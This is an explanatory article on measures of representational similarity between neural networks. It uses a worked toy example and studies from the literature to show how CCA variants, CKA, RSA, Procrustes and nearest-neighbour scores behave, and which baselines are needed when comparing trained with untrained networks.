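# Comparing untrained and trained neural networks: similarity measures, and trained models as evidence about their training data

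## Why compare a trained network with an untrained one?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Most of these are weights, which set how strongly one simple unit, called a neuron, influences another. Before training, the weights are random. Training changes them in small steps until the network performs some task well, such as naming the object in a photograph. There are too many weights for anyone to tell what a network has learned by reading them. AlexNet, the image classifier that made the approach famous, has eight layers and 60 million parameters. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) point out in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* that later networks are often much larger.

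Researchers therefore compare how different networks respond to the same inputs. An untrained network of the same design is an obvious choice to compare with a trained one, because it differs only in its weights, which still have their random starting values. If the two networks respond to a set of photographs in much the same way, training can't explain the similarity. If they respond differently, training may be the reason, but two untrained networks with different random weights also respond differently from each other, so a difference alone is weak evidence that training caused it.

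### From layers to a matrix

A network with $L$ layers is a chain of functions, each taking the output of the one before:

$$f = f^{(L)} \circ f^{(L-1)} \circ \cdots \circ f^{(1)}$$

Each neuron in a layer typically computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is the neuron's activation for that input.

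Random initialization sets a network's first weights. The programmer chooses a probability distribution, often a Gaussian centred on zero, and the software draws each weight from it independently. The weights have to differ because neurons that start with identical weights compute identical activations and receive identical corrections, so training could never make them compute different things. Each new draw gives a different untrained network with the same architecture. Even before training, a network turns every input into a definite pattern of activations, and similar inputs can produce similar patterns.

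To study one layer, a researcher fixes a set of $N$ inputs, runs them through the network and records the activations of the layer's $D$ neurons. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, define the layer's representation as the resulting matrix, with one row per input and one column per neuron:

$$R = \left(f^{(l)} \circ \cdots \circ f^{(1)}\right)(X) \in \mathbb{R}^{N \times D}$$

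For a layer of 512 neurons and the 10,000 test photographs of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes, the representation is a table with 10,000 rows and 512 columns. Row 37 holds the whole layer's response to photograph 37, and column 5 holds the response of neuron 5 to every photograph. Convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, produce a grid of activations per filter, which researchers flatten into one long row or average over. The representation depends on the chosen inputs as well as on the network, so showing the same network street scenes instead of animals changes the representation even though the weights stay the same.

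A similarity measure takes two such matrices, whose rows correspond to the same inputs in the same order, and returns one number. The two layers may have different numbers of neurons. The best-known measures are canonical correlation analysis (CCA) and centered kernel alignment (CKA).

### Why neurons do not line up

We can't simply subtract one matrix from the other, column by column, because column 5 in one network has no particular relation to column 5 in another. The numbering of neurons is arbitrary, since swapping two neurons in a layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change what the network computes. There is therefore no reason to expect two training runs that start from different random weights to produce neurons with the same function in the same position.

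Reordering is only the smallest part of the freedom. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, give the general case. Suppose a layer's activations $X$ go into a next layer with weights $W$. Multiply the activations by any invertible matrix $A$ and the next layer's weights by its inverse, and the product is unchanged, since $XA \cdot A^{-1}W = XW$. A signal that sits in one neuron of the first network can therefore be spread over fifty neurons of the second, with no effect on the output. (Whether a similarity measure should ignore every such change is a matter of dispute, because training itself is sensitive to some of them.)

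Kornblith and colleagues describe two attempts to match neurons between networks. One paired individual neurons by correlation. The other searched for groups of neurons in two networks that could reproduce each other by linear combination, but the largest matching groups in the intermediate layers were very small. Whole populations of neurons match better. Barrett and colleagues describe work in which networks trained from different random weights had units spanning overlapping subspaces even where the individual neurons differed. That is the reason for comparing entire matrices.

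Comparing only the outputs would avoid the problem, since an output labelled "dog" means the same in every classifier, but it can miss what training changed inside the network. As Klabunde and colleagues note, networks can produce the same outputs through different representations.

### Two questions and four baselines

Researchers compare a trained network with an untrained one to learn what training added to the random network's representation, and whether that addition describes the training data. The second question matters in practice when someone has a trained model but cannot see its training data. Even if training added something, the addition may not describe the data, because it could depend on the task or the optimizer and hardly at all on the particular examples.

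We cannot answer either question from a similarity score alone. If two layers score 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, whether that is high depends on the score the same procedure gives when what we are looking for is absent. This second score is called a baseline, and four baselines matter here.

| Baseline | What it leaves in place | What it takes away | Question it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled rows | Both sets of activations | The pairing of inputs | Are the representations related at all? |
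| Raw inputs | The likeness among the inputs | The networks | Is the relation merely inherited from the input? |
| Untrained network | Architecture and inputs | Training | Does the architecture alone produce it? |
| Random labels or other data | Architecture and a full training run | The link between inputs and labels, or the original dataset | Does it depend on the structure of this data? |

**Shuffled rows.** Keep one matrix fixed and put the rows of the other in random order, so that the first network's response to a dog now stands beside the second network's response to a truck. Every activation is still there; only the correspondence has gone. Compute the score again, and repeat with new shuffles. After $K$ shuffles, the chance of seeing the real score without any relation is estimated by

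$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one}}{K + 1}$$

Shuffled scores are often well above the near-zero values one would expect, and they rise with layer width. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that correcting for this can change a result. The hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, is that networks become more alike as they grow, even across vision and language, and that they approach a shared statistical model of reality. When Gröger and colleagues counted only similarity above the shuffled level, the convergence in global measures such as CKA largely disappeared, but agreement about which inputs are each other's nearest neighbours remained.

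The shuffled comparison has to repeat the rest of the analysis. Many studies search all pairs of layers and report the best match, and searching more pairs raises the maximum by chance. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) accounts for this by applying one permutation to all layers of a model and repeating the search after each shuffle. In a time sequence such as a brain recording, neighbouring moments resemble each other, and a free shuffle destroys that resemblance along with the pairing. For models of such recordings, *The Platonic Brain* (2026) uses a stricter test that slides one whole sequence against the other, which breaks the pairing but keeps the order.

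Two networks can have similar representations simply because they received the same photographs. When two photographs have nearly identical pixels, the early layers of almost any network will respond to them in nearly the same way. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) compared the first layers of two randomized image networks on 20 CIFAR-10 photographs and found a CKA similarity of 0.99. A trained network and a copy of it trained further on CIFAR-10 scored only 0.95, although they should be more alike.

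Their correction works on the table of similarities between every pair of images. Call this table $K$ when it comes from a layer's activations and $K^0$ when it comes from the pixels. For each network they fit the multiple $\hat\alpha$ of $K^0$ that best accounts for $K$, and keep the remainder:

$$dK = K - \hat{\alpha} K^0$$

CKA on the remainders gave 0.43 for the randomized pair and 0.72 for the trained pair, so the order reversed. This test used only twenty photographs, and its randomized networks were trained networks with heavy noise added to every weight, which is not quite the same as a fresh initialization. A larger test in the same paper partly supports the result. Cui and colleagues measured how often a pair of trained networks scored clearly above pairs drawn from 50 randomized ones. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, the corrected score picked out all of the trained pairs,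 while plain CKA picked out either none or 28% of them, depending on how the networks were randomized. From the fifth block on, neither score picked out more than 4%.

Architecture, as well as training, shapes a network's representations. A convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image, trained or not, and networks with that design might have similar representations for that reason alone. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten networks on CIFAR-10 and ten on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, and compared both groups with untrained networks. In the early layers, the two trained groups closely resembled each other but resembled the untrained networks far less, so the similarity between the trained groups in those layers required training.

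The same control applies to methods that look for meaningful features in language models. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports that its search procedure found no coherent features in three language models with random weights. The paper attributes the remaining signal to similarities among the input embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words at the model's input), which pass through the random layers. On that account, the untrained baseline here measures the same thing as the raw-input baseline, which is structure already present in the inputs.

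An untrained network's score also depends on how it is computed. Several studies have found that untrained networks rival trained ones at predicting activity in the visual cortex. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026) revisits one such finding, by the same researchers, for V1, the first cortical area to process visual signals. The untrained network had scored higher with images 224 pixels wide but not with images 32 pixels wide, the size used in training. The paper traces this apparent advantage to a normalization convention, a choice about how to rescale the responses before comparing them. Under an analysis specified in advance, the trained network scored higher throughout, in two separate brain-imaging datasets.

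**Random labels or other data.** A resemblance that requires training might still appear after training on almost any data. One way to test this is to keep the photographs but scramble their labels, so that "dog" is assigned to pictures of dogs, ships and frogs. A large network can still fit such labels, but only by memorizing them. In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with the true labels and five with one fixed set of scrambled labels, all to nearly zero training error, and compared them using a variant of CCA. All the networks were about equally similar in the early layers, but in the later layers the true-label networks were much more similar to each other than the memorizing networks were. The memorizing networks were no closer to each other than to the true-label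 networks, even though they had learned the same scrambled labels.

So agreement in the later layers depended on a real link between photographs and labels, and agreement in the early layers did not. The early layers may still depend on the photographs themselves, which scrambling the labels leaves unchanged. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) showed in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* that training on random labels aligns a network's weights with the principal components of the inputs, the directions in which the inputs vary most. These networks then learned new tasks faster than networks trained from scratch. A random-label baseline therefore removes the meaning of the labels but keeps the statistics of the images. Testing for dependence on the images requires changing them, as Kornblith and colleagues did with CIFAR-100. Their early layers were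 similar across the two datasets and their later layers were not, but the change was mild because both datasets consist of small everyday photographs.

### Passing one test does not pass the others

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) tested three of the four baselines with the same method. They broke each model's table of similarities among 22,248 object photographs into 50 dimensions, each a pattern of high and low values across the photographs, and scored how well each dimension reappeared in other models. The score already accounts for the shuffled-rows level, because anything below the 95th percentile of shuffled scores counts as zero. These are the average scores.

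| Comparison | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Random noise with trained models | 0.030 |
| Image pixels with trained models | 0.031 |
| Untrained networks with trained models | 0.047 |
| Trained models with each other | 0.196 |
| Untrained networks with each other | 0.223 |

The noise score is slightly above zero because about one chance match in twenty clears the threshold. Untrained networks, compared with each other, clear it by a wide margin, so they are clearly related even though they have learned nothing. Someone who used only shuffled rows as a baseline would find this shared structure and could easily credit it to training.

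Architecture does not explain all of the agreement between trained models. In the last two rows, untrained networks agree with each other at least as well as trained models do, but the score of 0.047 shows that the dimensions untrained networks share are mostly different from the ones trained models share. Seeing this requires comparing untrained networks both with each other and with trained models. The pixel score also indicates that the trained models' common dimensions are not simply the strongest patterns in the images.

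Training, then, built the structure that these models share. The models had learned from different collections, including ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, and LAION, a very large set of captioned images from the web. Mahner and colleagues found that differences in training data did not explain which models had more of the shared dimensions. When a dimension appears after training on either collection, finding it in a model does little to show which collection the model learned from.

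## How do the similarity measures work?

Similarity measures differ in what they count as a difference between two layers, so the same pair of layers can score 0.99 by one measure and 0.5 by another.

Four photographs are enough to see why. They show a black dog indoors, a white dog outdoors, a black cat outdoors and a white cat indoors. Suppose that three neurons respond to them, in that order, like this:

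$$a=(1,1,-1,-1),\qquad b=(1,-1,1,-1),\qquad c=(1,-1,-1,1)$$

Neuron $a$ separates dogs from cats, $b$ separates black from white, and $c$ separates indoors from outdoors. Each averages zero over the four photographs, and no two are correlated. Here $[a,b]$ means a layer made of neurons $a$ and $b$, and $3a$ means a neuron that responds like $a$ but three times as strongly. The layers $[a,b]$ and $[3a,b]$ hold the same information, but the species signal is three times as strong in the second. The layers $[3a,b]$ and $[3a,c]$ share a strong signal about species, but the weaker signal is about colour in the first and location in the second.

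In the formulas below, $X$ and $Y$ are representations of the same $N$ inputs, with $D_X$ and $D_Y$ neurons. Each neuron's mean is first subtracted from its column, so adding a constant to a neuron's activations doesn't change the score.

### Which changes should not matter?

A measure is invariant to a change if the score stays the same when we make that change to either layer. Klabunde and colleagues list the changes that researchers usually consider. Apart from adding constants, they are:

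- reordering the neurons;
- an orthogonal transformation, which rotates or reflects the activations by multiplying $X$ by a matrix $Q$ with $Q^\top Q = I$;
- isotropic scaling, which multiplies every activation by the same positive number;
- an invertible linear transformation, which multiplies $X$ by any invertible matrix $A$.

Reordering is a special case of an orthogonal transformation, and orthogonal transformations and isotropic scaling are both special cases of an invertible linear transformation. Rotations preserve all distances and angles between the activation patterns of different inputs. An invertible linear transformation may change them, because it can stretch one direction more than another, as when $[a,b]$ becomes $[3a,b]$.

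In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) wanted a measure unaffected by such stretching, because the next layer's weights can cancel it.

Kornblith and colleagues disagreed, mainly because training is sensitive to stretching. In a linear model, gradient descent (the usual training procedure) first learns along the directions in which the inputs vary most. Stretching the inputs along a different direction changes the order of learning, which can lead to a different solution if training stops early. Rotation has no such effect when the starting weights come from a distribution that is the same in every direction, such as independent Gaussians. They also observed that networks trained from different random weights develop similar large principal components, so the relative strength of different directions seems worth measuring.

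A similarity measure that is invariant to rotations, reflections and the rescaling of single neurons is invariant to all invertible linear transformations. This is because every invertible matrix is a rotation or reflection, followed by a rescaling of each axis, followed by another rotation or reflection.

Even a measure that ignores only rotation can miss differences that matter. Klabunde and colleagues give the example of word embeddings whose axes have meanings, such as a scale from "bright" to "dark", where rotation would destroy those meanings. Mutual information is at the other extreme, since no invertible transformation, linear or nonlinear, changes it. Kornblith and colleagues considered it useless for measuring similarity because, in a network whose layers are all invertible, the mutual information between any two layers equals the entropy of the input, whatever the layers compute.

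### Linear regression and canonical correlation

The most direct way to compare two layers is to predict one from the other. Linear regression fits every neuron in $X$ as a weighted sum of the neurons in $Y$, and the score is the share of $X$'s total variance that the fit explains:

$$R^2_{X|Y} = 1-\frac{\min_B \|X-YB\|_F^2}{\|X\|_F^2} = \frac{\|Q_Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X\|_F^2}$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of all entries. The columns of $Q_Y$ have unit length, are perpendicular to each other, and span the same space as the columns of $Y$. If we predict $[3a,b]$ from $[3a,c]$, the prediction fits the species neuron perfectly and the colour neuron not at all. The species neuron has nine times the variance of the colour neuron, so the score is 0.9.

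The score depends on the direction of prediction. Predicting $[3a,c]$ from $[a,b]$ also gives 0.9, but predicting $[a,b]$ from $[3a,c]$ gives only 0.5, because species makes up half the variance of $[a,b]$. Applying any invertible linear transformation to the predicting layer doesn't change the score, but the predicted layer can only be rotated or uniformly rescaled without changing the score.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) treats the two layers alike. It looks for a weighted sum of the neurons in $X$ and a weighted sum of the neurons in $Y$ that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. Their correlation is $\rho_1$. It then looks for the best second pair, with the condition that each new sum is uncorrelated with the earlier sums from its own layer, and continues until the smaller layer runs out of directions:

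$$\rho_i=\max_{w_i,v_i}\operatorname{corr}(Xw_i,\,Yv_i)\quad\text{with } Xw_i\perp Xw_j,\; Yv_i\perp Yv_j \text{ for all } j<i$$

No search is necessary in practice. As Morcos and colleagues explain, one can first whiten each layer, which means rescaling it until every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated. Write $C_{XX}$ and $C_{YY}$ for the covariance matrices of the two layers and $C_{XY}$ for the covariances between them. A singular value decomposition, which factors a matrix into a rotation, a set of stretching factors and another rotation, then gives all the correlations at once:

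$$C_{XX}^{-1/2}\,C_{XY}\,C_{YY}^{-1/2}=U\Lambda V^\top$$

The diagonal entries of $\Lambda$ are $\rho_1,\rho_2,\ldots$ and the usual score is their mean, though some studies average their squares:

$$\bar\rho=\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\rho_i,\qquad D=\min(D_X,D_Y)$$

Whitening discards the strength of each direction, so mean CCA is invariant to every invertible linear transformation. The layers $[a,b]$ and $[3a,b]$ therefore score 1. For $[3a,b]$ and $[3a,c]$, the species signals correlate perfectly and the leftover signals have zero correlation, so the mean is 0.5, even though the species signal is far stronger than the other.

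### Two attempts to discount noise

Giving every direction equal weight is a problem if many of them hardly matter, and Raghu and colleagues found that this is often the case. They kept only the 25 best-matched directions in a 512-neuron layer of a CIFAR-10 network, and the network classified nearly as accurately as before, without retraining.

Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) has two steps. The first finds each layer's principal components and keeps just enough of them to explain 99% of its variance. The second applies CCA to the remaining components and averages the correlations. The result doesn't change under rotation or uniform scaling, but uneven stretching can change which components the first step keeps.

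That cut-off can make the score jump. In $[3a,b]$, species accounts for 90% of the variance, so SVCCA keeps both directions. Its score against $[3a,c]$ is 0.5, the same as plain CCA's. If the factor is raised from 3 to 10, species accounts for 100/101 of the variance, just over 99%, so SVCCA discards colour and location and the score rises to 1.

Morcos and colleagues replaced the cut-off with a weighted mean. They had compared layers during training with the same layers at the end of training, and found that many canonical correlations were still changing long after the network's accuracy had settled. The 100 directions that had stabilized early remained stable for the rest of training, while the 100 that had stabilized least kept changing, which suggested that the changing directions were noise. An unweighted mean counts both kinds equally, so it tends to understate how much two networks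 share.

Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) weights each correlation by how much of the original layer its direction accounts for. If $h_i$ is the $i$-th canonical direction in $X$, scaled to unit length, and $x_j$ is the column of neuron $j$, then

$$\text{PWCCA}=\frac{\sum_i \alpha_i\rho_i}{\sum_i\alpha_i},\qquad \alpha_i=\sum_j|\langle h_i,x_j\rangle|$$

For $[3a,b]$ against $[3a,c]$, the weights are 6 for species and 2 for colour, and the score is 0.75. Swapping the layers can change the result because the weights come from $X$ alone. Rotating $X$ can also change it, because a sum of absolute values depends on the choice of axes. (The survey by Klabunde and colleagues lists PWCCA as sensitive even to reordering the neurons, but the formula gives the same sum in any order.) Kornblith and colleagues proved that if we square the inner products and the correlations, PWCCA becomes the regression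 score $R^2_{X|Y}$. In the example, the squared weights are 36 and 4, and the score is 0.9, the same as from regression.

Published PWCCA scores may not be comparable, because studies define the weights differently. Gröger and colleagues define $\alpha_i$ as the sum of the absolute values of the canonical direction's entries, without projecting the neurons onto it. If the directions have unit length, this definition makes the two weights in this example equal, and the score returns to 0.5.

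### Why invariance fails in wide layers

Kornblith and colleagues also proved that a score invariant to all invertible linear transformations can't distinguish between certain layers. Suppose two layers $X$ and $Y$ each have $D$ neurons, and both matrices have rank $N$, the number of inputs. Rank is the number of linearly independent rows or columns, so this requires at least as many neurons as inputs. Let $s$ be any score that doesn't change when we multiply its first argument by an invertible matrix. Then $s(X,Z)=s(Y,Z)$ for every representation $Z$.

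The proof is short. The $N$ rows of $X$ are independent, so we can add $D-N$ further rows $K_X$, perpendicular to them and to each other, and get a square invertible matrix. Do the same for $Y$ with rows $K_Y$, and define

$$A=\begin{bmatrix}X\\K_X\end{bmatrix}^{-1}\begin{bmatrix}Y\\K_Y\end{bmatrix}$$

Multiplying both sides by the first stacked matrix and looking at the top $N$ rows gives $XA=Y$. Since $A$ is invertible, $s(X,Z)=s(XA,Z)=s(Y,Z)$.

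When both layers are this wide, an invertible linear transformation can turn either one into the other, so a score that is invariant to all such transformations can't distinguish them, even if one is trained and the other isn't. The theorem's condition is on rank, so it may not apply to a wide layer with many redundant neurons.

With four photographs, subtracting the means removes one dimension, so CCA reaches its maximum when both layers have $N-1$ independent neurons, here three. Linear combinations of the neurons $a$, $b$ and $c$ can reproduce any pattern over the four photographs that averages zero. Any other layer of three independent neurons can do the same, whatever its neurons respond to, so the mean CCA between the two layers is 1. Linear regression has a similar weakness, but only the predicting layer needs to be this wide to fit any responses perfectly.

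Layers this wide are common in convolutional networks. One design in Kornblith and colleagues' paper starts with 96 filters applied across images of 32 by 32 pixels, which gives 98,304 activations per image, while CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. Extra neurons make it easier to find high correlations by chance long before a layer reaches the limit, so even scores below the ceiling need careful interpretation.

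### Centered kernel alignment

Measures that preserve distances between inputs escape the theorem. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) starts by comparing the inputs with each other inside each network and never has to match neurons. For the linear version, compute the $N\times N$ table $XX^\top$, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the dot product of the activation patterns for inputs $i$ and $j$. Compute $YY^\top$ in the same way. Multiply the two tables entry by entry, add everything up, and divide by the sizes of the tables:

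$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle XX^\top,\,YY^\top\rangle_F}{\|XX^\top\|_F\,\|YY^\top\|_F}=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

The score runs from 0 to 1 and is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, with each read as one long list of numbers. The right-hand form gives the same result from the covariances between neurons, and takes less computation when there are fewer neurons than inputs. Rotating a layer or scaling it uniformly doesn't change the score, but stretching it unevenly does. Statisticians already knew linear CKA as the RV coefficient.

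A second version replaces the dot product with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which turns the distance between two activation patterns into a similarity between 0 and 1:

$$K_{ij}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x_i-x_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the activation pattern for input $i$. We subtract the row and column means from both tables, then compare the tables with the same cosine. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how far apart two patterns can be before their similarity drops to almost zero, so a small $\sigma$ makes the score depend mostly on close neighbours. Kornblith and colleagues set $\sigma$ to a fixed fraction of the median distance between inputs. With a fixed absolute $\sigma$, doubling every activation would change the score.

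Linear CKA is CCA with each direction weighted by the variance it explains. To see this, use a singular value decomposition to write each layer in terms of its principal directions. Let $u_1,u_2,\ldots$ be the unit-length patterns over inputs along which $X$ varies, and $\lambda_1,\lambda_2,\ldots$ the corresponding amounts of variance (strictly, sums of squares). Let $v_j$ and $\mu_j$ be the same for $Y$. Then

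$$XX^\top=\sum_i\lambda_i u_iu_i^\top,\qquad YY^\top=\sum_j\mu_j v_jv_j^\top$$

and substituting these into the formula for CKA gives the last of these three lines:

$$\text{mean squared CCA}=\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i,j}\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2$$

$$R^2_{X|Y}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i}$$

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\mu_j\,\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}$$

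CCA, regression and CKA all add up the same squared overlaps between directions in the two layers. CCA counts every overlap equally, regression weights each one by the variance in the layer being predicted, and CKA weights each one by the variance in both layers.

In $[3a,b]$ the variances are 36 for species and 4 for colour. The CKA between $[a,b]$ and $[3a,b]$ is $160/(\sqrt{32}\sqrt{1312})\approx 0.78$, although the two layers contain the same information. The CKA between $[3a,b]$ and $[3a,c]$ is $1296/1312\approx 0.99$, although the second neurons, $b$ and $c$, are unrelated. This happens because a neuron that responds three times as strongly has nine times the variance, and it counts 81 times as much when it appears in both layers.

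One shared direction with high variance can therefore produce a high CKA score almost by itself. If a trained and an untrained network score 0.99, their representations may be similar in every respect, or they may share only one dominant feature of the inputs, such as overall brightness. To distinguish these cases, we need to look at how much each pair of directions contributes to the score.

Mean CCA has the opposite problem, because it gives strong and weak signals equal weight. When the layers are $[3a,b]$ and $[3c,b]$, with $a$ and $c$ unrelated, they share only the weak colour signal $b$. Mean CCA is still 0.5, as it was when the layers shared only the strong signal, but CKA drops from 0.99 to 0.01.

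Kornblith and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 networks trained from different random weights and found that the directions with the most variance were largely the ones the networks shared. This is some evidence for weighting directions by variance when the aim is to recognize what two trained classifiers have in common. In the last hidden layer, which has 64 units, the shared part had roughly ten dimensions, about as many as CIFAR-10 has classes. Most of the directions in that layer were therefore not shared, which a single high CKA score would not have shown.

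Canonical ridge adds a penalty $\kappa$ to CCA, which gives weightings between those of CCA and CKA. It multiplies each overlap by $\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa}\cdot\frac{\mu_j}{\mu_j+\kappa}$. With $\kappa=0$, every overlap counts equally, as in CCA, and as $\kappa$ grows, the suitably normalized score approaches CKA. Kornblith and colleagues advised against using canonical ridge for exploration because the choice of $\kappa$ is left to the user and changes what "similar" means.

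### Representational similarity analysis

Neuroscientists had been comparing tables of distances between stimuli for years before CKA reached machine learning. The review *Representational geometry* explains that this avoids having to match recording sites across two brain regions. The sites don't correspond one to one, just as neurons in two networks don't, and matching them usually takes extra data.

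Representational similarity analysis (RSA) builds one such table for each system. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* describes the basic form, a square symmetric matrix with one row and one column per stimulus. Each entry is the dissimilarity of the responses to two stimuli, and the diagonal is zero. The usual score is Spearman's rank correlation between the entries above the diagonals:

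$$\text{RSA}(X,Y)=\rho_{\text{Spearman}}\big(\{\delta(x_i,x_j)\}_{i<j},\ \{\delta(y_i,y_j)\}_{i<j}\big)$$

RSA's invariances depend on the dissimilarity $\delta$. With Euclidean distance, rotating or uniformly scaling a layer's activations doesn't change the score. Many studies instead use one minus the correlation between two activation patterns. Rotation can then change the score, because computing the correlation involves subtracting each pattern's mean across neurons, and a rotation can change that mean.

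Although both compare tables, RSA behaves quite differently from CKA because it uses a rank correlation. With Euclidean distance, RSA gives $[3a,b]$ and $[3a,c]$ a score of only 0.5. In $[3a,b]$, a dog and a cat of the same colour are 6.00 apart, and a dog and a cat of different colours are 6.32 apart. In $[3a,c]$, the slightly closer pairs are those in the same location. These two distances barely differ, but Spearman's correlation uses only the order of the distances, which changes between the two representations. An ordinary (Pearson) correlation of the same distances gives 0.99.

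### Procrustes distance and nearest neighbours

Procrustes distance rotates one layer to fit the other as closely as possible and measures what is left over:

$$d(X,Y)=\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\|XQ-Y\|_F=\sqrt{\|X\|_F^2+\|Y\|_F^2-2\|X^\top Y\|_*}$$

The last term, the nuclear norm, is the sum of the singular values of $X^\top Y$, so one singular value decomposition of this matrix gives the best rotation. Reflections count as rotations here. If one layer has fewer neurons, *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) describes adding columns of zeros to its matrix until the widths match.

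This is a distance, so 0 means identical up to rotation, and larger means less alike. It also grows with the overall size of the activations. *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) contrasts it with an angular version that uniform scaling leaves unchanged:

$$\cos\theta=\frac{\|X^\top Y\|_*}{\|X\|_F\,\|Y\|_F}$$

The formula resembles the one for CKA, but it adds up the singular values rather than their squares, so a strong direction dominates less. When both layers are $[3a,b]$, the species neuron counts nine times as much as the colour neuron, rather than eighty-one times as in CKA. $\cos\theta$ is 0.89 for the change of emphasis from $[a,b]$ to $[3a,b]$ and 0.90 for the change of content from $[3a,b]$ to $[3a,c]$, so angular Procrustes distance hardly distinguishes these two changes.

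Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, preferred Procrustes-type distances for another reason, which is that they obey the triangle inequality. This means that two networks that are both close to a third can't be far from each other. Clustering many networks by similarity relies on this property, and the usual scores based on CCA, RSA and CKA can violate it. For CCA, taking the arccosine of the mean canonical correlation gives a proper distance. The paper also defines a family of distances that whiten the layers to varying degrees before rotating them, ranging from angular Procrustes distance with no whitening to this angular version of CCA with full whitening.

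A nearest-neighbour measure gives up most of the information about distances. For each input $i$, find the $k$ inputs with the most similar activation patterns in $X$, and call that set $\mathcal N_X(i)$. Do the same in $Y$. The score, mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, is the average share of neighbours that the two sets have in common:

$$\text{mNN}_k(X,Y)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|\mathcal N_X(i)\cap\mathcal N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

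Huh and colleagues introduced the mutual nearest-neighbour measure in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) after CKA showed only a very weak trend towards alignment between models, even models of the same kind of data. They considered CKA's definition of alignment too strict for their purpose. Their measure is based on how much an input's nearest neighbours in one model overlap with its nearest neighbours in another. The overlap stays the same as long as each input keeps the same neighbours, so rotation, uniform scaling and many nonlinear distortions don't affect it.

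The score depends on $k$, which Huh and colleagues set to 10. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) points out that the overlap must be 1 when $k$ includes every other input. On the four photographs, $[3a,b]$ and $[3a,c]$ score 1 with $k=1$, because each animal's nearest neighbour is the other of its species. They score 0.5 with $k=2$ and 1 again with $k=3$, which includes all the other photographs. The paper also found that one of the original trends, in which better language models align more closely with vision models, weakens when there are more inputs to search for neighbours. Ties also need a rule, because in $[a,b]$, for example, the black dog is equally far from the white dog and the black cat. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), which uses both linear CKA and mutual nearest neighbours, specifies a fixed tie-breaking rule for this reason.

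Here are the scores these formulas give for the same small layers. RBF CKA uses a bandwidth of 0.4 times the median distance, RSA uses Euclidean distance, and the nearest-neighbour overlap uses $k=2$.

| Measure | Changes that leave it alone, besides reordering | $[a,b]$ and $[3a,b]$: same content | $[3a,b]$ and $[3a,c]$: strong signal shared | $[3a,b]$ and $[3c,b]$: weak signal shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
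| Linear regression, first layer predicted | Rotation, uniform scaling; any invertible linear map of the predictor | 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Mean CCA | Any invertible linear map | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| SVCCA, 99% of variance | Rotation, uniform scaling | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| PWCCA, weights from first layer | Uniform scaling; any invertible linear map of the second layer | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, uniform scaling | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
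| RBF CKA | Rotation, uniform scaling | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| RSA | Rotation, uniform scaling | 0.87 | 0.50 | −1 |
| Angular Procrustes, $\cos\theta$ | Rotation, uniform scaling | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Rotation, uniform scaling | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Measures with the same invariances can still give very different scores. Linear CKA and RSA, as used here, are both unaffected by rotation and uniform scaling, yet they rank the first two comparisons in opposite orders. Readers therefore need to know which measure and settings a study used to interpret the "representational similarity" it reports.

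### The layer-matching test of 2019

CKA became the standard choice largely because of one test. Kornblith and colleagues reasoned that if two networks have the same architecture and differ only in their random starting weights, then layer 4 of the first should resemble layer 4 of the second more than any other layer of the second. They trained ten small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and checked, for each layer except the final output layer, whether the most similar layer in each of the other networks was the one at the same depth.

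They repeated the test on ten Transformers that they had trained to translate English into German. The Transformer is the architecture behind most large language models. Each network had 12 sublayers, and the researchers recorded activations at four points within a sublayer. This table gives the percentage of correct matches. For the Transformers, it gives the lowest and highest percentages among the four points.

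| Measure | Convolutional networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1.4 | 85.3–94.9 |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9 | 75.9–89.5 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 87.0–96.1 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 36.9–83.7 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 73.6–95.6 |
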